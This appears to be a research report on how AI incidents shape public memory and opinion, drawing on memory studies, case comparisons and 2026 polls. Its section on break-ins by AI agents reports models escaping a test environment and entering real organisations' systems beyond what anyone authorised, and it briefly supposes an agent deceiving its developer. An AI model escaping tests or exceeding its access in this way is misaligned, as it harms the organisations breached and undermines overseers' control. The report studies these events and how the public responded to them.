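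Interference could strongly affect how people remember incidents involving AI agents. People have nothing similar to confuse the first widely reported break-in with, but they could easily confuse a tenth with the earlier nine. They might then forget which company was responsible and what went wrong, and keep only a general idea that AI agents break into things. The experiment did not test this, because it never asked people about a whole category.

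Results measured after one day also can't reliably show how well people remember a story over years. If a story lost 32% of its remaining effect every day, only about 7% would be left after a week, and nobody would still worry about an accident from 1979. Forgetting must slow down, or later reminders must renew the memory. A statistic that officials repeat every month might even stay in memory longer than a story the press tells once.

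### False stories that keep their influence

Some frightening stories about AI will turn out to be wrong or to have omitted something important. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, examined how much of a belief remains after a correction. Their 1,500 participants estimated what share of analysts had a good opinion of each of four imaginary companies, starting from 50%. They learned one analyst's verdict on each company, good or bad, and for two of the four, the analyst also gave reasons, such as an exceptional team of executives.

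Participants knew that the verdict had an even chance of being about a different company. After they made a first estimate, the researchers told them whether this was the case. If the verdict was about a different company, it and the reasons were irrelevant, and the estimate should have gone back to 50%.

After the correction, a bare verdict still shifted estimates by 1.3 percentage points, while a verdict with a story shifted them by 4.2. This difference of about 3 points was very unlikely to be due to chance. Stories had a larger remaining effect on video than in text (5.2 points against 3.3), but most of the gap between stories and bare verdicts appeared in both formats, and there was no clear evidence that video widened it.

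In a further experiment, participants knew from the start that the information was irrelevant, and the story still had about 3 points more effect than the bare verdict, so a missed correction doesn't explain the result. Musolff and colleagues think that a story makes people picture the company, and that this picture changes their starting point before they weigh the evidence. In two of the experiments, participants who said they hadn't used the irrelevant story still moved by about 1 point.

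When the researchers replaced the persuasive reasons with dull facts about offices and products, they found no significant difference between stories and bare verdicts. The estimated difference was 0.9 points, with a plausible range from −0.7 to 2.4, so the result doesn't rule out a difference about as large as the effect found for persuasive stories in text.

A shift of four points out of 100 is small, although the stories were short, bland and about fictional companies. The study also compared stories with a bare verdict of "good" or "bad" rather than with a statistic. Its most important limitation is that participants answered within minutes. Musolff and colleagues studied resistance to an immediate correction, while Graeber and colleagues studied how people forget true information. Neither study shows what happens when a false story about AI is corrected weeks later, which could easily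 happen if an apparent case of an agent deceiving its developer turned out to be a staged exercise.

### Whether a named victim matters

The evidence has become much weaker for the identifiable victim effect, the idea that people care more about one victim they can picture than about thousands they can't. If the idea is right, the family of one person who died after using a chatbot would get far more sympathy than all the people MiDAS falsely accused.

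Early studies supported the idea that people help identifiable victims more than statistical ones. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people were more willing to compensate others who had lost money if the losers had already been chosen, even without any personal details about them. A field study of charitable giving had a similar result. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) argued that identifiable victims evoke more sympathy, so they receive too much help and victims who appear only in statistics receive too little.

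Later attempts to repeat the main experiments did not reproduce their results. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2024 repeat of the 2007 study. The repeat found no effect, with an estimate of zero to three decimal places and an upper limit of 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) closely repeated another well-known experiment, from 2005, with 2,003 Americans and found no evidence that people gave more to a single identified victim. A reanalysis of earlier studies also put the average effect close to zero after allowing for unpublished results.

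These studies measured sympathy and donations, so they don't rule out an effect on news coverage or memory. A named victim gives a reporter someone to interview and turns a statistic into a story, which the memory experiments suggest people will remember better. But a name and a photograph alone may have less effect than journalists and charities assume.

### When attention moves on

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle", based largely on public interest in the environment. At first only specialists notice a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that someone can fix it. Next they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though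 usually more than before the cycle began, and the agencies and laws created at the peak often remain.

Downs's cycle describes how public attention rises and fades, but not how long each stage lasts. It still usefully qualifies the idea of cascades, because if every mention led to more mentions and nothing else competed for attention, a cascade would never stop. Most AI incidents probably drop out of the news long before they can change anyone's lasting views.

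News coverage of Love Canal peaked around 1980, but Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems in polls in 1987 and 1988. The polls show that concern lasted, but they are much weaker evidence of salience, because someone can pick hazardous waste from a list without having thought about it for months. Love Canal may therefore not be an exception. Superfund also kept attention on the subject, since Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to clean-ups by 1994 and each site could produce local news.

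Public interest in AI agents may not follow the usual cycle, because new incidents can occur before interest in the last one has faded, as happened after the Hugging Face breach. Repeated incidents could keep the subject in people's minds for years, but they could also make break-ins by AI agents seem as ordinary as data breaches, which rarely hold the public's attention for long.

Pollsters could find out which of these is happening by asking people to name, without prompting, something that has gone wrong with AI, and repeating the question a month and a year after a major incident. If people no longer named the incident but still said that agents often exceed their limits, it would have changed their beliefs even though they had forgotten it.

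## Kinds of incident compared: crashes, deaths, rogue agents and quiet errors

Very few surveys have asked people the same question before and after a major AI incident. The longest series comes from the American Automobile Association (AAA), which regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The evidence on chatbot deaths comes mainly from web searches, and the evidence on AI agents from a few focus groups.

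### A pedestrian's death in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel but did not prevent the crash.

AAA surveyed drivers in the December before the Uber crash and again in April, a few weeks after it. The share who would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% to 73%, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, as such polls typically do, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four points, so fear almost certainly rose. AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, not Uber's, so the result is one of the few signs from outside a laboratory that an incident with one company's product can affect how people see the whole technology.

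The Tempe crash may not have caused the whole rise. Another fatal crash that month involved a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* linked the loss of trust to both deaths. AAA did not survey anyone between the two crashes, so its figures can't separate their effects.

The rise also looks less dramatic beside AAA's other surveys. The later figures in the table come from the Los Angeles Times' *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (2019), Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

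| AAA survey | US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, weeks after the crash | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | about 60% |

Drivers were more afraid a year before the crash than just after it. The crash may therefore have interrupted a decline in an existing fear rather than created a new one. Most of the increase remained in 2019, but this doesn't show that drivers still remembered Herzberg's death, because AAA asked only about fear. The largest rise in the table, 13 points between 2022 and 2023, doesn't seem to have followed any single crash as well known as the one in Tempe.

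People can become less afraid of self-driving cars without becoming more comfortable riding in them. In 2024, a quarter of drivers told AAA they were uncertain about riding in one. AAA's research foundation found that people became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis between 2019 and 2025, but more comfortable with fully automated trains (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026, *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*). Malfunction was the most common worry at every level of automation.

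Few people can compare news about driverless cars with their own experience. Batur and Pendyala reported that, in a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, most had heard of driverless cars but about one in 14 had ridden in one.

### Adam Raine's death and the searches that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The case became national news only in August, when his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. Without the lawsuit, the public might never have heard of a connection with AI.

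*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used Google Trends to track public interest in AI risks from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked three times, each time with news coverage of a death: an unnamed Belgian man in April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III from Florida in October 2024, and Raine in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with coverage of Raine's case.

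Warnings about human extinction had no such effect. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a short statement on the risk, signed by many prominent researchers. But even at their peak these searches were very low, and searches for regulation did not rise afterward. An international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England that November had little effect on searches for extinction or regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute a small rise in "AI extinction" searches in August 2025 to interest in the suicides.

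Google Trends shows a term's popularity relative to the highest point on the chart, not how many people searched for it, so a steep rise from near zero could still represent a small share of the public. People also search out of curiosity or for school essays, so a search is weak evidence of fear. School essays probably don't explain this rise, though, since there was no similar rise in the three previous autumns.

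The difference in public response to the three deaths is harder to explain. All three people had confided in a chatbot, and Setzer was younger than Raine, yet only Raine's case coincided with a clear rise in searches for regulation. The other two had used products from much smaller companies, so more people may have recognized Raine's chatbot as one that they or their children used. Perhaps the earlier deaths also led the public to see a third as part of a pattern. Three cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

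Many parents were already worried about their children's relationships with AI when the story appeared. In June 2025, before the lawsuit, Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of five countries found that 52% of parents worried about their children forming a friendship with an AI, and 69% about a romantic relationship. Repeating those questions in the autumn would have tested the story's effect much better than search data.

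There is some evidence that people remembered the names. In focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up Setzer and Raine as examples of the worst that could happen, at least ten months after Setzer's story broke. The groups were discussing AI, so the recall wasn't entirely unprompted, but most AI incidents lack even this much evidence of being remembered.

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to press for regulation. They admit that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting political activity, and their data stop about a month after the lawsuit, too early to show how quickly interest faded.

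If the parents' account is right, the case is also relevant to alignment risk, because OpenAI did not want its product to contribute to anyone's death. But much of the public discussion has been about child safety. A reader could be very alarmed by Raine's death and support strict rules on chatbots for teenagers without connecting it to the idea that developers can't fully control what their systems do.

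### Break-ins by AI agents

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it, and five days later OpenAI identified the models as its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not realise until the announcement that their models had broken out of a test for a second time. Other companies then checked their records, and similar disclosures continued for two months.

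| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organisations |
| August | Meta | Broke into a real company with the same name as a fictitious target |
| September | Google | Entered three companies during a test in May |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Visited US government websites in unexpected ways |

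Anthropic described its cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. According to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), the company had searched more than 141,000 test runs. That is one incident in about 47,000 runs, but the rate is of little use for estimating how often an internet-connected agent would break into a real company, because a model can't do so from a test that has no internet connection.

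The disclosed incidents also had a common cause. A contractor called Irregular had mistakenly given Meta's model internet access, and Anthropic blamed the same mistake for its three cases. Irregular also ran Google's test, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026). Readers who saw these similar announcements could reasonably have thought that each company had discovered the problem independently. Several of the incidents are closer to one repeated mistake than to separate examples of careless testing. They are better evidence about the models, since models from different developers all entered real companies' systems when they had the chance.

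By late September, the threshold for news coverage seems to have fallen. OpenAI's agents had read public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, as well as census data. The company found no sign that they had used the regulator's passwords, reached private information or changed anything. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* still described the agents as "going rogue" in its website headline. Before July, an agent reading public web pages would hardly have made national news.

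On August 13 and 20, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans. Most participants did not know about the Hugging Face breach despite the heavy coverage, and many were horrified when they learned of it, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants compared it with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

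The comparison with films is weaker evidence because the script that participants heard had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood. Engagious was also testing messages in favour of safety rules, and it doesn't report how many people had heard of the breach. Even so, the groups suggest that the main obstacle to public alarm about rogue agents in August was that people hadn't heard the story, rather than that it didn't frighten them.

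In groups held in late July, Engagious used a script that relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives in particular found unconvincing. In August the firm replaced those warnings with the story of the breach, and participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not be the only reason their reactions changed.

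The breach could have high signal value because it contradicts something many people believe. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". News that agents had escaped a test would change these people's idea of what the technology is, as well as adding to its known faults.

Politicians reacted within days. On July 23 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. The bill cited the breach as an example, but its draft was dated July 13, before Hugging Face had announced anything, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The breach therefore illustrated an existing proposal. The bill would also require developers to report certain serious events, but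 only those outside structured testing, so the requirement might not have covered this breach. By August 10 lawmakers wanted AI companies' chief executives to testify, according to the OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

It is much less certain that the break-ins changed public opinion. In an October poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026), but a single poll can't show what they would have thought without the break-ins.

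### Rogue machines or careless companies

Several experts thought the press had drawn the wrong lesson from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test, and one critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argued that this was a human decision and that the AI had simply followed instructions. Comments by Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher, suggested that the instructions only partly explained the breach. As far as anyone could tell, the models had carried out the hack by themselves, with more autonomy than he had seen in any earlier cyber operation by a language model.

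Timnit Gebru, who directs an AI research institute in California, called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", according to The National (2026). She complained that journalists were writing about rogue models instead of what OpenAI had done. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, made a similar point in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026).

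John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, saw a commercial motive behind OpenAI's story. The company had announced in 2019 that an early model, GPT-2, was too dangerous to release in full, and it later received $1 billion from Microsoft. Thickstun thought investors took "dangerous" to mean "powerful". In *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, Wilkins (2026) used his comments to argue that the mainstream press had repeated the company's story too readily.

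Gebru thought OpenAI had played the incident down, while Thickstun thought the company liked to sound dangerous. Both could be right, since a company can exaggerate how capable its model is while saying little about its own negligence.

Accounts of the attack also differed. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that anonymous sources told Bloomberg the attack took hours, while others told Reuters that it lasted days and that OpenAI noticed only after someone notified the FBI. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens found the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic plausible but said outsiders could not fully check them.

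In late August, an independent review by METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, when people had previously believed there were only one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Early accounts had therefore understated the scale of the attack. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's own cases, with access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information.

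The signal value of the break-ins depends partly on how much the models are to blame, which METR's count does not establish. People who blame careless testing have reason to distrust OpenAI and perhaps Irregular, but if they blame the models, they have reason to worry about every company that builds similar ones. The evidence partly supports both views, because people made the break-ins possible and the models then went further than anyone had authorised. A headline about "rogue AI" covers only what the models did, which is also the part of the story most like a film.

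### Glue on pizza and fake celebrity images

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce so the cheese would stick. The advice apparently came from an old joke on Reddit, a discussion website. Screenshots spread quickly, and news outlets around the world covered them.

Google's glue-on-pizza error was unlikely to frighten anyone, because readers could see at once that it was absurd and no one was known to have been hurt. But it was very easy to retell. "Google told people to put glue on pizza" is the whole story, and it needs no technical knowledge and is unlikely to be confused with anything else. Most of the details of the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, would be lost in conversation.

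No before-and-after poll isolates the effect of the glue advice. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, only 25.6% of Americans by July 2026 agreed that generative AI could distinguish true from false, and 48.8% agreed that it could produce reliable content. Comic errors may have contributed to those doubts, but so would users' own experience of wrong answers. Comic errors probably affect how useful and trustworthy people think AI is more than how dangerous they think it is. They could even reduce concern about alignment, since someone who thinks of AI as a machine that recommends glue may find it hard to believe that the same technology could break into a company.

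Deliberate misuse can reach the public directly, without depending on journalists. In January 2024 users of the social network X shared sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift, and one post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. Views are only a rough guide to awareness, because one person can account for several and some viewers may not have realised that AI had made the images. Still, few AI incidents have reached so many people this directly.

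The girls in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly suffered much the same harm a few months before Swift did, but the British press covered their case only after parents had organised. Swift was famous enough to get coverage without such efforts. In both cases, the obvious culprits were the people who made and shared the images and the websites that hosted them. We can therefore learn a lot from these incidents about what people will do with AI tools, but almost nothing about whether AI systems pursue aims of their own.

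### Nevada's at-risk students

Nevada's case involved hundreds of thousands of children, but most Americans have probably never heard of it. The state gives schools extra money for "at-risk" students, and until 2023 that meant every child whose family income qualified them for free or cheaper school meals. The state then switched to a machine-learning system from the company Infinite Campus. The system uses about 75 factors, such as test scores, household size and how often parents log in to the school's website, to give each student a score from 50 to 150 for how likely they are to graduate.

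The number of Nevada students who qualified their schools for at-risk funding fell from 271,618 to 63,049 in a year, according to the Nevada Department of Education. *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) describes three charter schools where the number fell from about 1,700 to 45. At another school, more than 250 children had low family incomes and about a dozen were homeless, but the state's AI system classed none of them as at risk, according to a New York Times report that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald republished as *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*.

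Nevada's decision to count only students with scores in the lowest 20%, more than the algorithm itself, seems to explain why 200,000 needy children dropped out of the count. The state had about 485,000 students, and 20% of that is 97,000, close to the official figure of 97,395. About a third of those students already brought in more money as English learners or students with disabilities, which left 63,049. The algorithm chose which children were in the group, but people chose the cut-off that largely fixed its size. Infinite Campus's founder told Lieberman that his company built the tool and left such decisions to the states.

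Total at-risk funding rose from $66.9 million to $197.8 million because the state paid far more for each student who still qualified. In the Carson City district, the number of qualifying students dropped from 2,561 to 289, but the money went up from about $670,000 to $907,000. Schools with many poor children who had decent scores did badly. At the state's average rates, the three charter schools' money would have fallen from roughly $420,000 to $140,000. Their director said the formula punished her for helping children succeed.

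Whether this counts as an error depends partly on what the money is for. State officials wanted to concentrate it on students who might not graduate, and argued that $200 or $300 per child had been too little to provide real help. Critics thought that hunger or depression should count even when a child's grades were good. There were also complaints that the company kept its weighting of the factors secret. The company reported accuracy of about 95%, which is less impressive given that a forecast that every student would graduate on time would be right about 80% of the time.

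The story passed the first step, because Education Week and The New York Times both covered it with AI in the headline, but it seems to have stopped at the second. The harm was a cut to tutoring or college classes, some schools gained, and a reader would need several paragraphs to understand why anyone was upset. Reporters also could not show that any particular child had suffered because of a score.

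The dispute did last, but mainly among people in Nevada's school system. A state lawmaker was still questioning the secret algorithm in January 2025, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* shows that campaigners were pressing the state's funding commission to change the cut-off in May 2026. Nobody seems to have polled Nevadans on whether they trust AI less as a result.

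### The kinds side by side

In the table, M marks a cell based on some measurement, and J marks a cell based on judgement. The column on victims records what is known.

| Kind and case | Dread | Novelty | Identifiable victim | Apparent intent | Signal value | Spread | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash (Tempe) | High (J) | High in 2018 (J) | Yes | None (J) | High: fear of self-driving cars rose 10 points (M) | Wide (J) | Fear still at 71% in 2019 (M) |
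| Chatbot death (Raine) | High (J) | Medium (J) | Yes | Unclear (J) | High: more searches for "AI regulation" (M) | Wide: peak in searches for "AI suicide" (M) | At least some months (J) |
| Rogue agents (Hugging Face) | High (J) | High (J) | A company, but no person | The machine's own (J) | High (J) | Heavy coverage, but most focus-group participants unaware (M) | Too early to tell (J) |
| Misuse (Swift images) | Medium (J) | Medium (J) | Yes | Human malice (J) | Low for alignment (J) | Wide: 45 million views of one post (M) | Medium (J) |
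| Comic error (glue on pizza) | Low (J) | High in 2024 (J) | No | None (J) | Medium, for reliability (J) | Wide (J) | High, as a joke (J) |
| Quiet error (Nevada) | Low (J) | Low (J) | Schools, but no well-known child | None (J) | Low (J) | Narrow (J) | Years, but local (J) |

Only six of the 36 cells outside the victim column rest on a measurement, and none of those six is about dread, novelty or intent. The measurements also differ in kind, and a ten-point rise in a national survey is much stronger evidence than a firm's impression from a few focus groups.

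With that caution, no single quality seems necessary for an incident to spread. The glue advice spread without dread or a victim, and the Hugging Face breach became a major story although nobody was hurt. Dread and signal value seem to matter more for how the public reacts afterwards, since the Tempe crash and Raine's death, the only two cases with any measured public reaction, probably rank high on both. The agents are the only case in which the machine appeared to have a purpose, but they had no individual victim. An agent that killed someone while pursuing a task nobody had given it would combine an apparent purpose with a victim, and might well affect public opinion more than any case in the table.

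### What famous cases can't show

The main weakness of this comparison is that most of the cases were included because they became famous. A quality that famous incidents share might be just as common among forgotten ones. For example, if nine out of ten famous incidents had a named victim, but so did nine out of ten forgotten ones, having a named victim would not explain why some incidents became famous.

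| | Forgotten incidents with a named victim | Chance of fame with a named victim | Chance of fame without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named victims are common | 900 | 9 ÷ 909 = 1% | 1 ÷ 101 = 1% |
| Named victims are rare | 100 | 9 ÷ 109 = 8.3% | 1 ÷ 901 = 0.1% |

In the first row, having a named victim makes no difference to whether an incident becomes famous, and in the second, it makes an incident about 74 times more likely to become famous. The ten famous incidents are identical in both rows, so we couldn't distinguish the two situations by studying only those ten.

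The Nevada case is a little useful here because it affected many people and left little trace in public debate. But two national publications covered it, whereas no journalist has described the most obscure AI failures. It also doesn't fit well as a quiet error, because much of the outcry was about a cut-off that people, not the AI, had set.

Comparisons within one kind of incident are more useful. The three chatbot deaths were alarming for similar reasons but had quite different effects on searches for regulation, which suggests that something other than dread, perhaps the fame of the product, made the difference. For crashes, a researcher could draw a random sample from the US road-safety regulator's list, then check how much coverage each one received and whether anyone remembers it. Most would be minor collisions that nobody wrote about, and comparing them with the Tempe crash would show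 which of its qualities were unusual.

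## What polls show about incidents and public concern

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are a rough test of whether incidents change public concern, because they were new, the press covered them heavily, and pollsters were already asking Americans about AI several times a year. If well-known incidents quickly make people more worried, polls from that autumn should show more concern than earlier ones.

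Autumn polls found a lot of worry about AI but little sign that the break-ins had added to it. Pollsters repeated three questions, and the answers showed slightly more concern on one, almost no change on another, and less concern on the third. Even the small rise may have had another cause, because leaders of AI companies began warning about their own technology in the same weeks.

### Worry before July 2026

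Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. It was 52% among the 3,488 adults surveyed on June 22–28, 2026, about a month before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

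The overall share was stable between 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Other questions showed concern rising shortly before the break-ins. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost back to the 40% of 2023. Gallup's figures are lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose.

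The best baseline comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which finished interviewing two days before OpenAI's disclosure. The share expecting AI to harm the country had not clearly changed since the winter. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI had not clearly changed either, at 65% in the winter and 68% in the summer.

If concern was already rising, a later poll would probably have found more of it even if no agent had broken into anything. A fair test therefore has to compare the autumn figures with the level expected from the earlier trend, as well as with the spring figures.

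### Three questions with an earlier answer

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll that repeated a question from the previous month. Quinnipiac repeated its question about harm and good in a second release with the same title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026). Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) compares its September and October surveys.

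| Pollster | What it measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Share who say AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September 17–20) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Share who expect more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 19–23) | 53% (released September 30) |
| Navigator Research | Favourable minus unfavourable views of AI, in points | −9 (September) | +1 (October 1–5) |

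Only Quinnipiac's two figures come from before and after July 21. Reuters/Ipsos took its earlier reading in August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their break-ins, so the three-point rise covers only the change from August to September. If the first disclosures had alarmed people at once, the August figure would already include that effect. Reuters/Ipsos has asked the question since March, and 39% was the highest result so far, but that doesn't show when the increase began.

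The rise is also small enough to be chance. A poll interviews a sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different answer. The usual measure of this uncertainty for a share *p* in a sample of *n* people is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August one was about the same size, the standard errors are:

- August: √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277) = 1.343 percentage points
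- September: √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) = 1.365 percentage points

The uncertainty in the change combines both:

√(1.343² + 1.365²) = 1.915 points

Multiplying the standard error of the change by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points. If opinion had not changed, about 95 out of 100 such pairs of polls would differ by 3.8 points or less, and about 12 would differ by three points or more. Using the published three-point margin for each poll gives a slightly wider margin for the change, about 4.2 points (3 × √2).

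Opinion may still have changed. The estimated three-point rise is compatible with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven. Reuters/Ipsos would need about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point change. Most national polls are far smaller, so an incident could easily shift opinion by three points without pollsters detecting it.

Quinnipiac's result has the same limitation. Its March poll had a margin of 3.3 points, and if the September one was similar, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points. The measured change was a fall of two points, but the true change could have been a rise of nearly three. The result seems more informative when compared with the earlier trend. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm than good rose by about a point a month. At that pace it would have reached roughly 61% by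 late September, but Quinnipiac found 53%. There was no particular reason to expect the rise to continue at a steady pace, but concern on this question seems to have levelled off just as the break-ins became news.

Navigator's figures changed the most. Favourable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% and unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%, a net change of ten points. With 1,000 people in each survey, a typical size, chance alone would rarely produce a swing of more than 8.4 points. But pollsters also weight their samples, counting some respondents more than others to match the population, which adds uncertainty. If weighting added as much here as it did in the Annenberg survey, the 8.4-point margin would grow to about 10.8 points, so even this swing may be due to chance.

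These three comparisons offer little evidence that the break-ins caused a large and lasting rise in general concern. A ten-point shift, like the one the American Automobile Association measured after the Tempe crash, should have shown up in at least one of them. They could have missed a rise of two or three points, or a short-lived reaction in late July.

### The same worry in different words

Pollsters asked several questions in the autumn about AI threatening or destroying humanity, and the answers made alarming headlines. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A smaller share,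 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction in a poll that ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos published on October 21 (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

Earlier polls varied just as much. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* describes a survey of 1,509 Americans from the summer of 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, a US magazine, ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026.

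| Poll | Question about AI | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that it will cause the end of the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Concern about it dominating humans | 69% at least somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of it | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026, in Landymore | Chance that it could destroy humanity | About 67% moderate or higher |
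| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that it could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC News and partners, October 2026 | Risk of human extinction | 33% high risk |

The June and September questions are too different for their results, 27% and 73%, to show that fear nearly tripled over the summer. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could call it unlikely and still be very concerned. "Could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than "will cause the end". Verasight's 69% came from a question closer in meaning to Quinnipiac's, asked a year before the break-ins, so a high level of worry about powerful AI did not depend on them.

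A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that YouGov's question could be about either how likely respondents think human extinction is or how bad they think it would be. Nearly everyone thinks it would be bad, so people who read the question the second way would raise the figure. The ambiguity matters less when comparing years, as long as people read the question the same way each time. But a vivid incident might change how they read it, by making them take an abstract possibility seriously.

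Part of the fear of AI that pollsters record may be a more general unease about technology. When YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming one, 41% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that it would end the human race (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). Some of them were presumably thinking of AI, and others of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

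Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose from. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development outright. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who agree to a pause would probably choose something milder if they could. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

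### Rogue agents or people with bad intentions

The break-ins were mainly evidence that agents can exceed their limits, so they should have affected worry about AI acting on its own more than worry about AI in general. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so.

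The 33% looks low after two months of news about agents breaking into companies. It may have risen since June, but there seems to be no earlier result for the same question to compare it with. The question also forced a choice, so people who chose human misuse could also be very worried about agents. Misuse is a reasonable answer for someone who has seen many scams and deepfakes and read one story about a rogue agent.

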